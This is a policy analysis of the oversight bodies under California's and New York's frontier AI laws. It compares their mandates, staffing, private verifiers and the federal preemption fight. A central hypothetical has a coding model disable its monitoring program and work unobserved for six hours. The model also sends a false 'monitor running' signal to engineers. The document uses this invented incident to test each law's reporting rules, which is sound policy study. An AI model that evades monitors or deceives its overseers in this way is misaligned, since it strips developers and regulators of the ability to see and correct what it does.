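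Anthropic's change of position undercuts the claim that developers as a group consider binding rules premature, but it is weaker evidence that California can write good ones. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a developer that already employs many safety researchers could meet strict standards more cheaply than a smaller rival. Anthropic's plan would give independent evaluators a developer's unredacted risk report and access to that developer's most capable models, and would let the evaluators publish their disagreements.

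Developers may also object to the 48-hour deadline, since trade groups already thought 15 days might be too short to learn the facts. SB 53 requires so little in a report that a company could probably file one in two days. But without a required follow-up, a shorter deadline could lead companies to send Cal OES less information, though sooner.

Others may find the plan too narrow because it deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination by automated systems, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors told CalMatters that auditors licensed to test for catastrophic risks would make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible for the licensing system, but testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires different skills from testing whether it treats job applicants fairly.

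The first published reactions to the report were mostly favorable. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, urged Newsom and the Legislature to act on it immediately. Cuéllar, speaking for Anthropic, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Newsroom America took the supportive comments it collected from the governor's press releases, which were unlikely to include criticism.

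### Status in early December

The recommendations have no legal force. Developers still have 15 days to report an incident under SB 53, and they can decline to hire a verifier.

Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session in September. In November, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged him to call one or use his existing powers. An ordinary bill would take longer, because most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. A bill that passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. GovOps should have published its criteria for verifiers by then, so a requirement to hire a verifier could rely on an existing licensing system.

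Governor-elect Becerra, who takes office in January, promised prompt legislation on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" in a written statement that CalMatters quoted. He has also said AI companies should not grade their own safety. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there, so another legislator will have to lead the effort in Sacramento. State legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

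## The agencies compared on mandate, expertise and budget

Legislators in California and New York have proposed four main designs for the body that receives frontier AI developers' reports. Only the last two in the table became law.

| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed, September 2024 | Cal OES under SB 53 | DFS office under the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | Cal OES | DFS office |
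| Who can demand more | The division, in annual certifications | Attorney general, for full safety protocols and audit reports | Nobody | DFS office, by writing a rule for all developers |
| Who makes rules | The division | GovOps, with the board's approval | Cal OES, only to accept a federal standard | DFS office |
| Who penalizes | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; DFS office for registration and payment failures |
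| Who pays | Developers, through fees | State budget | State budget | Developers, through a share of the costs |
| Expertise the law requires | None | Specialists on the board, but none on the staff | None | None |

None of the designs required the people who read incident reports to know anything about AI.

The DFS office has a stronger mandate than Cal OES because it can require more information by rule, while Cal OES can only ask for it. The division proposed in SB 1047 as introduced would have had a similar power. Developers that could not reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in their models would have had to submit annual certifications, and the division could have required them to include any information it considered useful.

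Attorneys general also have powers under other laws, such as the power Bonta used to subpoena OpenAI, and they would keep these powers under any of the four designs. The designs mainly affect how much an attorney general knows before using these powers.

### An invented incident under each design

In the following invented incident, both versions of SB 1047 have become law and the model is large enough to fall under all four designs.

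At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large AI developer find that a model they use to write software has switched off the program that monitors it. The model had worked unobserved for six hours. It hurt nobody, and its weights stayed on the company's servers. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the engineers establish that the model had also sent their dashboard a false signal that the monitoring program was still running.

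| Design | Is a report due? | Deadline | Who reads it | What the reader can do next | Where the process stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced | Probably | Thursday 4 March | Frontier Model Division | Require better monitoring from developers and advise the attorney general | The division cannot order the developer to stop using the model |
| SB 1047 as vetoed | Only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Thursday 4 March | Attorney general | Demand the full safety protocol, and sue if the developer broke the law | A penalty requires harm or an imminent threat |
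| Cal OES | Only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | 16 or 18 March | Cal OES | Ask questions and forward the report | The developer can decline to answer |
| DFS office | Only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Saturday 6 March | DFS office | Ask questions, forward the report and write a rule | A new rule would probably come too late for this incident |

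As introduced, SB 1047 counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as an incident if no user had requested it. A model that worked for six hours after disabling a monitor would probably have qualified, even without the false signal. The division could then have told developers to run their monitoring programs on computers that the models cannot reach.

The original bill required the attorney general to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the law. The vetoed version made lawsuits optional. The first penalty could have reached 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor. For a model that cost $200 million by that measure, the maximum would have been $20 million.

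The result under the vetoed version would depend more on what the model could access. If it could access only the code for one minor product, the developer could argue that the risk of mass casualties or a $500 million loss had not increased. That argument would be much weaker if the model could access the servers that store its own weights.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would also have regulated internal use directly. A company would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards, before its staff used the model for ordinary work. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could therefore have looked for a violation that began before the incident and asked a court to order changes. Calvin explained that California courts grant such orders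 only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A developer that had already repaired its monitoring and withdrawn the model might have avoided an order.

The false signal matters under SB 53 and the RAISE Act because this part of the definition covers only deception. If the model had switched the monitor off without hiding it, probably neither law would require a report. Even with the false signal, the developer would have to decide whether the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It might conclude that the model was only trying to finish its work faster because the monitor had slowed it down.

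If a report is due, New York should receive it at least ten days before California's deadline. That deadline depends on whether the developer discovered the incident on Monday, when it found the monitor switched off, or on Wednesday, when it found the deception.

The developer might owe a penalty even if it does not have to report. California and New York both require a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Suppose the developer promised in its framework that an engineer would respond within ten minutes whenever the monitor stopped. If nobody responded for six hours, the attorney general could sue the developer for violating its framework.

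The attorney general would first have to find out. An employee might call, or the company might reassess the risk and include the result in its next quarterly summary. The DFS office is allowed to send such a summary to New York's attorney general, but SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES send one to California's attorney general.

### What it takes to staff an expert body

The UK AI Security Institute tests the abilities and safeguards of leading models with their developers' consent. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 times the $618,000 a year Newsom requested for Cal OES's work on SB 53. The institute cannot penalize companies, and it does a lot of original research that a state would not need for reviewing incident reports.

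The EU AI Office is closer to a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and fine the developers. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Only some of them work on the most powerful models, because the office also helps carry out the rest of the EU's AI Act. The Commission pays for the office out of the wider EU budget, so its staff size is easier to compare than its spending.

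A state that only had to read reports would need fewer people than either body. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. A team of ten could assign at least one person to each company, but testing the companies' models would take many more people and a lot of computing power.

Hiring even ten specialists would be difficult on state pay. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research engineer jobs at more than $300,000 a year, plus equity. New York's governor earned $250,000. Newsom requested $309,000 per position for Cal OES, but that probably has to cover benefits and other costs as well as salary. The UK institute reduced the gap by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service pay, which brought some research salaries to about £145,000.

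Hiring rules are another obstacle. Both states' constitutions require officials to fill most civil service jobs on merit, normally through competitive examinations. A standard examination for IT staff is unlikely to identify someone who can judge whether a model will deceive its monitor again. California also bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. A former OpenAI engineer who kept shares in the company might therefore have to sell them before reviewing its reports.

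Some specialists will accept lower pay for public work, but neither agency has publicly identified an employee who tested frontier models for a living.

New York's charge on developers can fund more positions, but the RAISE Act does not exempt those positions from the state's pay and hiring rules. The office may find it easier to hire contractors or borrow experts from universities.

### A light recipient backed by the attorney general

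California chose this design in 2025, and Brookings supports it as a starting point. According to Brookings, disclosure lets California gather evidence for later rules without restricting a technology that is still changing. Much of SB 53 also requires what the leading companies already claimed to do, so a state may not need a large agency to explain new duties to them.

The lawsuit against OpenAI gives this view some support, because Bonta investigated and sued without a specialist AI regulator. But he was responding to an attack that its victim had made public. In the hypothetical incident, only the developer knows what happened, so the attorney general might never hear of it if the developer decided it did not qualify and no employee came forward.

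Brookings describes the annual reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". A feedback loop requires someone in government to read the summaries and respond, which SB 53 does not require Cal OES to do. Brookings also asks whether regulators can keep up with models that change every month. With two positions, Cal OES will probably have trouble keeping up.

### A state's own expert regulator

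In 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked Wiener to let the Frontier Model Division audit developers. GovOps also called for stronger oversight in November 2026, when it recommended state safety standards and emergency shutdown orders.

Its supporters can argue that assessing the hypothetical incident depends heavily on technical judgment. An expert would ask which systems the model could reach, whether it had disabled monitors before, and whether the company's fix would stop it from trying again. An official who could not ask these questions would have to accept the developer's account of the danger.

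In 2024, Anthropic objected that the science was too immature for a state body to prescribe safety practices. That objection applies to setting standards but much less to reading reports, because an official can learn why a monitor failed without telling every company how to build one.

The shortage of specialists is a more lasting problem. If several states built their own teams, they would compete for the same few specialists to review the same companies. States could instead share a team, but that would require sharing reports, which California's law does not clearly allow.

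A small expert staff would improve any of the four designs. Giving a state regulator the power to set standards or shut down models is harder to justify until the state has hired people who can use that power well.

### Licensed private verifiers

Senator McNerney and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan built their 2026 laws around private auditors, and GovOps now wants the state to license those auditors. Using private auditors avoids some of the hiring problem, since private firms can pay market salaries and charge developers for the work.

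But the state still needs experts to decide which firms are competent, and it has to deal with the commercial pressure on auditors that METR's Rif Saurous described. A state that cannot judge a developer's tests will probably have trouble judging an auditor's opinion of them.

In the hypothetical incident, a verifier working inside the company could also examine the monitoring program that week, while an auditor who came once a year might not arrive until November, eight months after the company had withdrawn the model.

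The vetoed SB 1047 would have connected auditors to enforcement better than the 2026 laws do. Auditors would have had to list any violations they found, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report. Verifiers could supply much of the expertise that Cal OES lacks, but only if a later law also requires them to share their findings with the state.

### Leaving the work to the federal government

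At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued for a consistent national standard. He warned that conflicting state rules were especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is weak evidence about SB 53 and the RAISE Act because it rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, while the heaviest duties in these two laws apply only to large companies. The two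 laws also share most of their wording, so complying with both should cost much less than complying with two unrelated laws.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposed broad federal preemption but wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He would leave the states in charge of issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division would take away most of the work California and New York gave their agencies.

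Fiefia's own bill would have given similar work to Utah by requiring large developers to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. The two positions are compatible if states do the work only until Congress acts. He told the panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. A federal agency could hire one team for the whole country and work more easily with the intelligence services. But Congress has not created a mandatory reporting system for frontier developers. If it removed the state agencies before creating one, nobody in government would have a right to receive developers' reports.

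### Federal preemption since December 2025

If federal law preempts, or overrides, the state laws, Cal OES and New York's DFS office could lose most of their frontier AI work even if neither legislature amends its statute.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the U.S. attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and a state could keep its law and give up the money.

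The administration has also pressured state legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it died in the state Senate. The letter had no legal force, and other factors may have contributed to the bill's defeat. But because the bill closely resembled SB 53, the letter suggests that the White House objects to this kind of state reporting system.

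In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement about when federal law overrides state AI laws, using Colorado's as an example. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. A state may therefore change its law under pressure even if the federal government has not won in court.

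Congress has the clearest power to override the states but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a three-year ban, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Keith reported that Fiefia told the December panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

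Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as the state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. This would affect the state bodies in different ways:

- **Cal OES** could lose both the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, which make up nearly all of its work under SB 53.
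- **The DFS office** could lose the same documents. If a court also treated registration as a transparency duty, the office could lose its charge on developers too.
- **GovOps** could find that the state may not require developers to hire the verifiers it licenses.
- **The attorneys general** would lose their penalties under the two AI laws but keep their general powers, because the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws of that kind.

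The word "new" might protect duties already in force when the federal law passed. On that reading, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive, but California could not add the 48-hour deadline or mandatory verification that GovOps recommended.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws in force if they protect the public more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

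The revised bill would go to a Congress that Democrats control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats will still need Republican help, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The state agencies keep their mandates for now, and Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

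A federal floor would also require someone to decide which law protects the public more. Suppose the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report every loss of control, while California gave them 48 hours but required a report only if somebody was hurt. California's law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A court could uphold the state's whole reporting system, strike it down or keep only the shorter deadline, and Cal OES would not know which reports it could require until the court ruled.
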